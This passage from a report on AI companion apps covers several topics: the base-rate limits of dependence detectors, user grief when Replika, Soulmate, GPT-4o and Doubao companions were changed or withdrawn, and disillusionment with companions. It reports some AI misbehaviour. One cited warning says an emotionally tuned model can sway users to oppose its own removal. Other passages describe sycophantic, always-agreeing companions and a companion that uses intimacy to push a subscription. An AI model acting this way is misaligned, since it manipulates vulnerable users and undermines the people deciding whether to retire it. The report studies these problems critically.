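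The test was also easier than real use. One message in five in the test showed the behaviour being detected, whereas in the full records even trust in the AI's personal advice appeared in fewer than one in 60. When a behaviour is rare, a detector that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Why most alarms can be false

A hypothetical service has a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are dependent. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

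| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users are dependent, or about 12%. If p is the share of users who are dependent, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of other users it wrongly flags, the proportion of flagged users who are dependent is

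s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p. If 5% of a companion app's users were dependent, 83% of the users flagged by the same detector would actually be dependent. A company therefore cannot assume a detector that works well on a companion app will work on a general-purpose assistant.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common dependence is. In the example, the detector flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. Even a low estimate can consist mostly of false alarms. If a classifier flags 0.15% of users but wrongly flags just 0.1% of those who are not dependent, about two-thirds of the users it flags are not dependent. An estimate like OpenAI's is hard to interpret without the classifier's error rates for users, measured in a sample where dependence is as common as it is in reality.

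How a company should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If it asks all 11,335 flagged people whether they are happy with how much they use the chatbot, nearly 10,000 will see a question they did not need, which is a minor nuisance. If it locks them out for a day, it will cut off those same people without good reason, and some of them may have few other sources of comfort. The lockout could also distress people who are dependent, and it would miss the 150 dependent people who were not flagged. Companies that are legally required to detect dependence will also flag many people wrongly and miss others.

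If the company followed each flag with a second test that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 92% of the people flagged by both would be dependent, but the company would miss 285 dependent users instead of 150. In practice, two programs analyzing the same chats would often make the same mistakes, such as taking a love story literally. Asking users directly whether they have tried to cut down would provide more independent information.

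Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If someone keeps asking an app for its verdict on a relationship, the app might ask for their own view first, and if someone seems to be withdrawing from friends, it might suggest contacting one. Stronger measures would require stronger evidence than a detector alone can provide. They also warn that monitoring users this way can become surveillance.

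### Comparing dependence with spending

The researchers could not use the surveys and donated chats to test whether dependent users are more profitable than others, the first of the five signs of exploitation, because they did not have the companies' payment records. Users could report their own spending, but few know how often they saw an offer, and none can know what their conversations cost the company in computing.

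A company has all of this information. It could ask a random sample of users whether they had tried and failed to cut down, then link their answers to payments, computing costs and attempts to cancel. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged and knew who subscribed, although those scores may have concerned dangers other than dependence. Outside researchers could analyze records without names or chats, so that the company could not choose which results to publish or use individual answers for marketing.

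## What happens when a company changes or withdraws a companion

When a company changes or withdraws a companion, researchers can observe how users react instead of asking them to imagine it. This is a natural experiment, because happy and unhappy users face the same change and none of them chose it. But the change usually reaches everyone at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

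### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's Garante ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied what happened next. Luka, Replika's owner, strengthened the app's age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, worldwide and without warning. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

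The researchers collected 12,793 posts made in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to label the emotions in them. Posts per day quadrupled after the removal, and the share that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%. Negativity did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the increase. Posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321, which indicates that many users were also reacting as customers who had lost something they had paid for.

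The programs that labelled the posts somewhat overestimated the grief. Two of the researchers read 100 posts labelled as sad, of which 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion. The negative mood lasted nearly a month, until the data ended, so it is unclear when it lifted.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to "identity discontinuity", the impression that the companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memories. A Replika that kept its name, face and memories but began to reject its user could therefore seem like someone else.

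To test this explanation, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn the original companion. On a 100-point scale, the average was 8 if the update changed nothing and 51 if the companion became cold. A second experiment, with 302 users, tested improvements. Mourning averaged 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 if the companion could now talk to thousands of other users and be in love with 600 of them. Even an update that users regard as a technical improvement can feel like a loss if it damages the relationship. Because the researchers assigned the updates at random, the experiments are good evidence about what causes the feeling, but the participants only imagined the updates.

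Mourning also seems to differ from ordinary disappointment with a product. In one survey, 120 Replika users expected to be about as disappointed to lose Replika as to lose their favourite app, but they expected to mourn Replika more. A pet was the only loss they expected to mourn more than Replika. Luka's chief executive helped recruit these users through official channels, so they were probably unusually loyal.

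On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the removal, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to their original companions.

### Soulmate closes

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in September 2023, so its users could not get their companions back in this way. They had realised only a few days beforehand that they would lose access. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, saw them discussing the shutdown online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025).

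Banks surveyed 60 users. According to the Syracuse University School of Information Studies, a few were disappointed and others were deeply distraught. One man, whose companion was called Anne, told Banks, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life." The users knew their companions were not real people but said their own feelings were real. Many said they had experienced loss or isolation, or described themselves as introverted or autistic.

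Users understood Soulmate's closure differently depending on what they thought the companion was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's finding that some saw it as a deletion, others as a departure or a death. Those who thought the companion was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only within Soulmate mourned a permanent death.

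Sixty volunteers recruited on a forum cannot show how common deep grief was among the app's thousands of users, but their accounts show that people can grieve for a companion without being deceived about what it is. Banks worries that such people may get no support because others do not recognise their loss as legitimate. Psychologists call this unrecognised grief "disenfranchised grief".

### OpenAI retires GPT-4o twice

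GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most people could go on using ChatGPT for the same tasks, but some had a companion that they identified with the old model, and they protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, for example by calling it a friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not getting to say goodbye.

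Lai also examined whether the loss of choice had turned private grief into a protest about rights. Of the posts that explicitly said OpenAI had taken away users' choice, 31% demanded rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of other posts. They were not clearly more likely to express grief. Almost all of the difference in demands came from 31 posts with words such as "forced", so it is weak evidence for a general rule. It also seems natural for people who complain of coercion to talk about rights.

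Users who had chosen the restored model did not always get replies from it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a chat about a sensitive or emotional subject, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts up to the end of March 2026 and classified them with a small OpenAI model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% said no other model was an adequate replacement. Only 2% of all the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about finding an alternative. People who had happily moved to another model had little reason to use the hashtag, so this figure is weak evidence of how many users found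 a substitute.

OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and needed more time to change, but it also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's safety improvements. The company therefore saw part of what the protesters wanted back as a fault it had tried to correct.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

In late 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The change followed the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had talked intensively to one of the characters. *"Death" of a Chatbot* calls the ban much needed but reports that several users experienced it as "absolute hell".

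This is the least studied of the four cases. *"Death" of a Chatbot* draws most of its posts from a Character.AI forum but reports little discussion there of safety measures aimed at minors. Teenagers had a good reason to keep quiet, since complaining about the ban could reveal their age. A handful of angry posts therefore cannot show whether most young users were distressed, relieved or bored.

The ban could still provide better evidence than the other cases because it had an age cut-off. People aged 17 years and 11 months are very similar to people who have just turned 18, but only the first group lost their characters. Researchers could compare the two groups' sleep, loneliness and time with friends before and after the ban. Some teenagers will have lied about their age, which would weaken the comparison but not make it useless.

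The loss is also unusual because the characters still exist. A 17-year-old knows that adults are talking to the same character and may hope to return to it at 18. However, the planned sale of the platform excludes the accounts of users under 18.

### Ambiguous loss

When an app closes, its users at least know that the companion has gone. After the Replika update, a user could open the app and find a companion that had the same name and face but seemed like a stranger. The psychologist Pauline Boss uses the term "ambiguous loss" for cases where someone is neither clearly present nor clearly absent, such as a relative with advanced dementia. Such losses are hard to mourn because people cannot be sure what has ended.

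ChatGPT's switching between models could have a similar effect. A companion might answer warmly about a film and then, when the user mentioned feeling low, reply in another model's voice. Users quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* described companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". They distinguished the companion from the company's software and believed the real companion was still intact behind it.

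For this study, Poonsiriwong and two colleagues at the MIT Media Lab gathered 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums, used a language model to find those about endings, and read about 800 closely. The close reading is more useful than the paper's estimate of more than 80,000 posts about endings, which is probably much too high. Two of the researchers read 500 random posts themselves and found that 10% concerned endings, which would imply a total of about 31,000.

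People who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. They rewrote instructions, looked for ways around the restrictions and moved old chats to other services. One user kept feeding saved conversations and letters into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who thought the loss was final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on.

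Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to reach closure most easily. One said that the companion had helped them realise they were transgender, and left it to live openly offline. Another agreed strict rules with a non-romantic AI assistant, including no "one last message" and no replacement character. However, a married man who chose to delete an app in which he had played a prince guarded by a female knight wrote that he felt broken.

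These patterns may partly reflect why people post. Someone who thinks a companion can be repaired will ask a forum for help, while someone who has accepted the loss may write a farewell or nothing. People who choose to leave may also have been less dependent or had more support than those who lose a companion against their will. The posts therefore make it plausible, but do not establish, that hoping for a repair prolongs distress and that choosing to leave eases it.

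In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people imagined that their companion had become colder. Average mourning fell from 51 to 39 when they were told that the company would let them restore the original. This result is compatible with the idea that reversibility prolongs distress, because these participants were assured that they could restore the companion, while many forum users only hoped they could. The experiment also measured an immediate reaction, whereas the trouble described on the forums came from weeks of failed repairs. When the companion had not changed, the offer to restore it raised mourning slightly, from 8 to 16. The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

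### How users try to keep a companion

Some users prepare for an update long before it comes. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people with AI partners. Coping with updates and loss was one of six main themes. Members also shared pictures of themselves with their partners, and some wore wedding rings. One member said her companion, Kasper, chose a ring from photos she sent him. Rings and pictures last through an update, but keeping them does not prove that a person is preparing for a loss.

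Preserving the companion itself is harder. Users save chat logs, write summaries of the companion's character and copy its instructions and stored memories. They can give this text to another model, but they cannot copy the original model, so the result is at best a close imitation. One user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* had only "partially" reincarnated a companion on Google's Gemini, while another was content that a partner from ChatGPT was "now running in Kindroid".

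Whether such a transfer succeeds depends partly on what the user thinks the companion is. Someone who thinks it consists of shared memories may accept a new model given the old chats. For Rui's user, a perfect copy of the chats would not have been enough without GPT-4o. Lai argues that people who believe their companion is inseparable from a particular model can do little except protest, because taking it elsewhere makes no sense to them.

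A closure in China in July 2026 provides some evidence of which responses users discuss. ByteDance announced on 4 July that it would remove user-built characters from its Doubao assistant on 15 July, the day new rules on emotional dependence took effect. Ling and Zou (2026), in *After the lights go out*, followed 114 accounts on the social network Weibo that posted both before and after the closure. The table shows the share of the accounts' posts that mentioned each response. A post could mention more than one.

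| Response | Before closure | After closure |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the service to stay, or opposing the closure | 43% | 44% |
| Saving records | 20% | 16% |
| Moving the character elsewhere | 13% | 11% |
| Rebuilding the character | 4% | 3% |
| Using another AI service as a substitute | 2% | 1% |

Accounts that had used more language about companionship or farewell before the closure later posted more about saving records and rebuilding characters. This fits the idea that people who value the relationship want that particular character back, rather than any chatbot that does the same job. But the researchers counted discussions, including reposts and news, so the figures do not show how many people saved or rebuilt anything.

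### People who do not post

Forum posts over-represent distressed users. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and each account posted about ten times on average. Most users probably noticed little or adjusted without comment. But people who are ashamed of an AI relationship may grieve without posting about it. OpenAI estimates that only a small share of its users show heightened attachment, but even that share would be far more people than joined the protest.

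Most studies also end too soon to show who recovers. The Replika data stop 25 days after the update, the posts Lai studied cover nine days, and Ling and Zou followed accounts for only 12 days after the closure. Of the 692 accounts that posted about Doubao during the notice period, 578 did not post about it afterwards. Some of those people may have stopped caring, and others may have been too upset to write. Wu studied posts spanning eight months but did not measure how individual users' wellbeing changed.

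Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, searched four academic databases and found only 14 studies that met their criteria. They conclude that the evidence links disruption to distress but doesn't show that one causes the other. Reports of depression or withdrawal came mostly from what users said in interviews or online, not from clinical tests. The review left out studies behind paywalls, so it may have missed some relevant ones. They are right to ask for research that follows the same people over time.

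Such research might find benefits as well as harm. According to the review, some users spent more time with other people after losing a companion. A person could grieve for a month and be better off after a year, or could stop posting and remain lonely. Researchers cannot tell from a user's anger in the first week which of these will happen.

### The provider's dilemma

When a company finds that its companion is harming some users, changing it may hurt many others whom it was not harming, but doing nothing lets the harm continue. Delay makes the problem worse because new users keep forming bonds with the companion. A company that finds a fault in testing can fix it before anyone is attached, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-4o after people had been talking to it for more than a year.

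Attachment can also make a harmful model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. This can happen without any plan by the model, since people naturally defend something they love. A company therefore cannot judge how good a model was for its users by the size of the protest. It also cannot dismiss the protesters as addicts, because people also object when they lose something that helps them.

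Luka partly created its own dilemma in 2023. The Italian order concerned Italians' data and reports about minors, but Luka removed erotic role-play for adults everywhere. Better age checks would have caused much less distress if they had worked. Character.AI's choice was harder, because the minors it wanted to protect were the ones who would lose their characters.

Luka restored the feature only for people who had joined before February, which is a possible compromise. Closing a risky feature to newcomers stops the number of attached users from growing and lets existing users keep what they have. This would suit a feature whose main danger is that it draws people in, but it would be a poor response to a model that harms its long-standing users most.

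A company can also profit from a loss it caused. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* notes that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Free users who missed a companion would have had to subscribe to get it back, like Locke's captain, who has lost his anchors and must buy one from another ship. There is no evidence that OpenAI removed the model to sell it back, and old models cost money to run. Still, a company could avoid that suspicion by temporarily restoring a withdrawn companion for everyone at no extra charge.

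### Notice, export and planned endings

Companies have differed widely in how much warning they gave and what they let users recover.

| Change | Warning | What users could keep or recover |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | The original companion, after seven weeks |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | A few days | Versions they rebuilt elsewhere |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | The same model, within days |
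| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | Newer models in the same app |
| Doubao, July 2026 | 11 days | Saved records, or a move to a sister app |

Notice gives people time to say goodbye, save their chats and tell a friend what is happening. It does not always prevent grief, as the Soulmate users showed, or protest. Posting under #keep4o peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance. But by then the movement was larger and the loss was permanent, so the peak does not show that notice failed. Several weeks' notice seems reasonable for a commercial decision. If a companion encourages self-harm, even a day's delay could be dangerous, so the company should act at once and explain the change afterwards. A company should also stop selling long subscriptions once it has decided to close.

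Alcívar Ponce and colleagues recommend letting users export their conversations, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* adds that the files should be in an open, readable format. Exports cost little, respect what users have written, and make it easier to move to a competitor. Users can keep the archive as a memento, but they can also use it in endless attempts to restore a companion, like the user who kept trying to revive one from saved chats. That risk is a reason to tell people honestly how well a transfer is likely to work, rather than to withhold their records. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their characters to its sister app Maoxiang, but the two apps' servers are not connected, according to Sixth Tone.

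De Freitas and colleagues suggest giving users access to earlier versions of a companion. This has the best experimental support of the proposed remedies, although mourning in their experiment remained well above the level for an unchanged companion. It is also expensive, and it defeats the purpose of the change if the old version was unsafe. A company could instead run both versions side by side for a few months, so users could get to know the new one before losing the old one.

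The most ambitious proposal is to plan for an ending from the start. *"Death" of a Chatbot* presents designs in which the companion appears as a cloud, which people expect to disappear. When a user makes progress, for example by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider ending their relationship with the companion. It reviews what they have practised and encourages them to write to someone they know. The researchers have not yet tested whether these designs help.

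Planned endings would suit someone who uses a companion to practise conversation before starting a new job. They would be much less suitable for a housebound person with nobody to write to, and the researchers acknowledge that some users may prefer an AI relationship. A subscription company also has little reason to suggest that a paying customer leave.

In one of the designs, the companion proposes the ending. This could backfire, because users in the same study who thought a companion had changed of its own accord often described a breakup. A plain message from the company that gives the date, the reason and a way to save the chats might hurt less than a farewell that sounds like rejection.

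## How users discover a companion's limits

A companion can disappoint its user even if the app never shuts down or changes, because the user slowly notices limits that were there from the first day. Users describe four such discoveries: the companion forgets, it repeats itself or agrees with everything, it cannot share a life outside the chat, and its affection is something a company produces for paying customers.

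### Seven conversations with Mitsuku

People were tiring of chatbots well before companies built companions on language models. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University had 118 people, mostly students, talk seven times over three weeks to Mitsuku, a four-time winner of the Loebner Prize for chatbots. According to *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), participants at first found Mitsuku funny and admired how much it knew, but were generally disappointed after a few chats. Intimacy, empathy and similar qualities declined from one conversation to the next, and feelings of friendship were low.

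Mitsuku repeated itself, barely recalled earlier chats and sometimes gave replies that made no sense. Participants liked its occasional references to a previous conversation, so Croes and Antheunis saw memory as an obvious thing to improve. But everyone in the study talked to Mitsuku, so there was no comparison group, and some of the decline may have been boredom with scheduled chats that participants had not sought out.

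Chatbots' memory has improved greatly since then, but evidence on whether this changed the pattern is mixed. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* followed 25 Replika users for 12 weeks and found that their relationships formed gradually instead of fading. In a student thesis, Sharma compared four weeks of Replika with four weeks of Kuki (formerly Mitsuku). Replika held people's interest better, which Sharma attributes partly to its memory, though the two products differ in many other ways. In the strongest test, the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made little difference to most outcomes.

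Novelty still wears off, but users can now stay attached after it does. In that trial, attachment grew while enjoyment faded, whereas Mitsuku's users lost interest without ever feeling close to it. The averages may also hide large differences between users. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* notes that laboratory studies of groups and studies of individuals in everyday life contradict each other. Its researchers conducted 11 separate case studies because they doubted that averages could describe a friendship.

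### Three sets of interviews and a pile of complaints

Zhang and Li (2025) interviewed 14 women in China for *The Real Her?* in July and August 2024, for about half an hour each. They looked for women in love or intimate with an AI companion, although several regarded theirs as a friend or counsellor. Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 Chinese-speaking users aged 21 to 34 for *The fragility of AI companionship*. Most described a romance, and 17 of the 25 used ChatGPT.

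In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) follow 16 young adults' AI relationships from beginning to end. They seem to draw on the same interviews as their study of companions that resist a breakup. After an interview of about an hour, 12 participants spent up to a week selecting screenshots of important moments, and one more shared a complete chat log. The researchers call this a diary study, but participants compiled the diaries afterwards and could leave out whatever they liked. Thirteen of the 16 had had conflicts with their companion. Seven had broken up with it, and five of those had gone back.

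Complaints offer a different kind of evidence because users write them without being asked by a researcher. In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) searched about 158,000 posts and comments from Replika's Reddit community, written between March 2017 and the start of 2021. They used keywords to find the 14,081 that mentioned a fault or used the language of intimacy. They define a bug as a mismatch between what a user expects and what the system does, so a companion that cannot comfort anyone has a bug only if its user expected comfort from it.

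Half of the 14,081 posts contained intimate language such as "I love". The paper's figures imply that about 8,000 posts mentioned a fault, but that only 976 of these, or 12%, also used intimate words. Those 976 posts scored as slightly more positive than the other complaints, which Vidler and Middleweek interpret as a sign that users felt love and pain together. But their software scored posts largely by the words in them, and "love" counts as a positive word even when the writer is miserable.

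### It forgets

A companion's forgetting does the most damage to users who want it to know them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants used to tell his ChatGPT companion almost everything, but he didn't tell it about an argument with his mother because "her [the companion's] context keeps breaking" and he would have had to explain the background again. Replika users on Reddit described companions that kept asking about relatives who had died. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* calls the work of remembering on a companion's behalf a form of "emotional labor".

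Better memory makes lapses rarer but cannot easily abolish them. Suppose a user refers to something from the past ten times a day, and the companion recalls it correctly 99% of the time. The chance of at least one lapse in a month is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A lapse may also hurt more when it is rare. Someone whose companion has recalled every birthday for a year has good reason to expect it to remember a bereavement, whereas nobody expected that of the chatbot Mitsuku.

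Most of Zhang and Li's participants, by contrast, were indifferent to losing their chat records. One said it "just means I can start new conversations", and another found the conversations so repetitive that there was little to lose. People who use a companion to invent stories can start a new one when its memory is wiped.

### It repeats itself and agrees

In the Replika forum posts that Vidler and Middleweek collected, "scripted" appeared 1,378 times, more than three times as often as "forgot". Modern companions rarely recite a fixed script, but users still learn to predict them. One participant in *The Real Her?* complained that her companion was "always agreeable and never challenges me", and another said that real people surprise you.

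Constant agreement led some of Zhang and Xie's participants to doubt that anyone else was there. One compared the conversation to looking in a mirror. Another, who was in a romance with ChatGPT, wondered whether it was only a reflection and asked, "Am I just deceiving myself?" Several said they felt empty after intimate conversations.

Agreement also attracts people. In their study of breakups, Chen and Hiniker describe a woman who turned to her companion more often because she could count on him to agree with her. But constant agreement is a problem when a user wants to learn something from the companion's opinion. Suppose half of a user's plans are good. A frank friend praises 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, so a plan the friend praises has an 82% chance of being good. If a companion praises every plan, a plan it praises still has only a 50% chance of being good. Once a user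 works this out, the companion's past compliments become worthless along with any future ones.

Some users notice a companion's limits without becoming disillusioned. One Character.AI user could not tell whether her companion had given her the right answer or only the one she wanted to hear, but she thought he had helped her either way.

### It has no life outside the chat

Users know from the start that a companion has no body, but they discover only later how much this matters to them. A Replika user in Chen and Hiniker's study could describe a film to her companion and get an intelligent reply, but only because the app had looked up things to say. "She wasn't seeing it. She wasn't experiencing it", the user said. The user turned the romance into a friendship and later ended it. Another woman felt the absence most when she travelled, because she wanted her companion beside her whenever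 she saw a beautiful view.

Engineers can do less about this than about memory. A companion on a live video call could remark on the view, which might satisfy the traveller for a while, but it would not satisfy the woman who wanted someone to have watched the film.

Some people leave a companion without being disappointed in it. One participant started an AI relationship after a breakup and deleted the app two months later, when she was spending more time with friends and no longer needed the distraction. She had not found out anything about the companion, so a study that counted every departure as disillusionment would misclassify hers.

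### Its affection earns money

One of the two doubts users have about a companion's affection is whether it feels anything. A woman who used the Chinese app Maoxiang barely spoke to her companion for a time because she kept wondering, "did he genuinely like me and actually enjoy being with me?" Someone running a free model at home could have the same doubt.

The second doubt, that a companion's affection is a sales tactic, arises only with commercial products. One man in Zhang and Xie's study had exchanged a few sentences with an AI girlfriend when it asked, "Can I tell you a secret?" and said it wanted to take the relationship further. He concluded at once that the app was meant to get him attached so that he would pay for a subscription. Several others were uneasy about paywalls and emotional prompts to upgrade, and could not tell whether a warm message was meant to benefit them or the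 company.

This man lost little, because he became suspicious before he became fond of the companion. Someone who reaches the same conclusion after a year has to reconsider every affectionate message from that year. But payment doesn't always spoil the relationship. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought the benefit to their mental health was worth $40.

Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* distinguished the companion from the company behind it, and blamed the company or its regulators when something went wrong. A user who concludes that the company is greedy can still believe that the companion is on their side, which may explain why so few of those interviewed ended the relationship completely over money.

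### How a fault becomes a betrayal

A user may feel unloved when an AI companion forgets their miscarriage. The same software fault could make a calendar app lose an appointment, but the app's owner would just be annoyed, because people expect different things from a companion than from a calendar.

Marketing helps set that expectation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the label "AI companion" presents the system as a social partner. Lott and Hasselberger quote testimonials from Replika's website in January 2025, including one from a user who said their mood, life and relationships had improved almost instantly. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants chose Character.AI after seeing a user show off her chats in a TikTok video that presented it as a relationship app.

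A person who arrives with this picture is likely to take warm replies as signs of care, and to confide accordingly. When the companion then fails, the user may think it has stopped caring, which no one would think of a calendar. In the chat records that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one user told the companion, "It feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship." The user may later decide that the companion never cared and that the company had pretended it did, and so see the software fault as evidence of deceit.

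Each step is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence. A researcher could show people one of two advertisements for the same chatbot, one promising a friend who cares and the other a program for conversation, and a week later make the chatbot forget something personal they had told it. If this account is right about how much marketing matters, the first group should feel more hurt by the same lapse.

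Expectations also come from films, other users and the conversation itself. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had a relationship with Claude, which Anthropic sells as a general-purpose assistant. Claude had promised to love her forever, but after a safety change it refused intimate conversation and told her it could not promise to stay the same. She accused it of dishonesty. No advertisement had told her that Claude would love her. A company can create such expectations without advertising them if it lets its model make promises the company does not intend to keep.

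### How often users become disillusioned

None of this shows how common disillusionment is. Thirteen of the 16 people (81%) had conflicts, but even if the researchers had drawn those 16 at random from all similar users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 96%. For the five of seven who returned after a breakup, the equivalent range is 29% to 96%.

Chen and Hiniker found their participants through online communities and public posts, so the sample was not random. Zhang and Xie asked their participants to recall moments of doubt or discomfort and heard about many, as would be expected. The word "conflict" also covers lovers' quarrels that are resolved the same day, which need not involve any loss of trust.

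The interviews probably also miss some disillusioned people, such as those who installed an app, found it dull and deleted it on the second day. Memories also change, so someone who has left a companion may describe the relationship as more foolish than it felt at the time. To estimate how often disillusionment happens, researchers would have to enrol people on the day they downloaded an app and keep asking them about it, even after they stopped using it.

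### Is disillusionment a harm?

Users describe a lot of suffering in the interviews. An 18-year-old who had used a companion to get through his exams said afterwards, "I wish that I had not needed it." A woman who had skipped classes to chat with her companion watched videos mocking people like her and began to question herself. One of Zhang and Xie's participants gave up on AI relationships after her last AI boyfriend broke down, because training a replacement each time had left her exhausted and powerless.

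Leaving can also bring back the loneliness that led people to the app. A man who stopped using Kindroid because he was ashamed of it soon returned, since "then I do have a boyfriend". The Maoxiang user who had questioned her companion's sincerity could not stay away for more than a few days, and compared it to taking drugs. Both had learned something true about their companions, but knowing it did not make them better off, at least at first.

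However, a false belief can do more harm the longer it lasts. A user who spends two hours a day with a companion will have spent 60 hours on it if they recognize the belief is false after a month, and 730 if it takes a year. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants made statements suggesting that their companion might one day join them in the physical world or after death. One had stopped his bicycle at night to look for his companion. Disillusionment might relieve and protect people with beliefs like these.

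Users who discover a companion's limits can still keep its benefits. A Replika user who wished for a companion that could watch films kept the confidence she had gained from its pep talks, and made friends at college whom she might otherwise have been too awkward to approach. Others lowered their expectations and stayed. A woman in Zhang and Xie's study had refused to correct her companion's replies because she thought it would make the relationship less authentic. Once she saw the companion as an AI and not a living being, she corrected it freely and enjoyed it more.

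If a company encouraged a user to believe that its companion cared, the pain of losing that belief is part of the harm the company did, even if a friend or a newspaper article ended it. In the same way, when someone is hurt to learn that a partner has been lying, the lying is to blame. Someone who thinks only happiness matters may sometimes conclude, after weighing the grief against the hours saved, that the user was better off deceived, but that seems wrong as a judgement about responsibility. The argument does not apply where the company was honest and the user hoped for more than it had offered.

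The optimistic view also has a weakness, because understanding what a companion is does not reliably help people leave it. One of Zhang and Xie's participants said that you know the words come from an algorithm and "you are still moved to the point of tears". *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) likewise describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed but still attribute intentions to it. The people who left and stayed away tended to have something to go to, such as college, friends or the end of exams. For someone without any of these, disillusionment may mean only that the companion gives less comfort than before. Disillusionment therefore seems best described as a recovery when the user has somewhere else to take their needs, and as a harm, or at least a loss, when they don't.

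### Do reminders help?

In an opinion paper of February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people a chatbot is not human may not work and could do harm. Laws requiring such reminders appeal partly because, if users must lose an illusion, it is better to lose it early. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out the case against them. Users already know what they are talking to, as Michal Luria also pointed out, and become attached regardless. Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it is not a person who might judge them or gossip, and confiding increases closeness, so a reminder could strengthen their attachment instead of weakening it.

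They also think that reminding users a companion is not human could cause distress. Some users take comfort from a companion and are sad that it is not human, and a lonely person may feel lonelier when reminded. They warn that, in the worst case, a reminder that the companion is out of reach in this world could encourage a suicidal user to try to join it. They think reminders might do less harm in less emotional conversations. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to find the best wording.

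Their paper argues from other people's research rather than from a trial of reminders, but some of the interviews support it. A ChatGPT user told Chen and Hiniker that "it feels really bad" to realise mid-conversation that he was talking to an AI. When a woman declared her love to DeepSeek, it replied that she should love someone in the real world. She found this very painful, kept asking for three or four days, and eventually got it to agree to a relationship. The Mitsuku study could support the opposite view. Mitsuku often repeated that it was a robot, and Croes and Antheunis thought this hindered friendship. They saw that as a problem for designers to fix, but a legislator worried about dependence might want that effect.

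Experiments have so far tested the effect of what people are told before or during a single conversation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised studies with 492 people. In emotional conversations, an AI created more closeness than a human partner did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. Labels clearly matter to people who might otherwise mistake an AI for a human, but companion users are seldom in that position.

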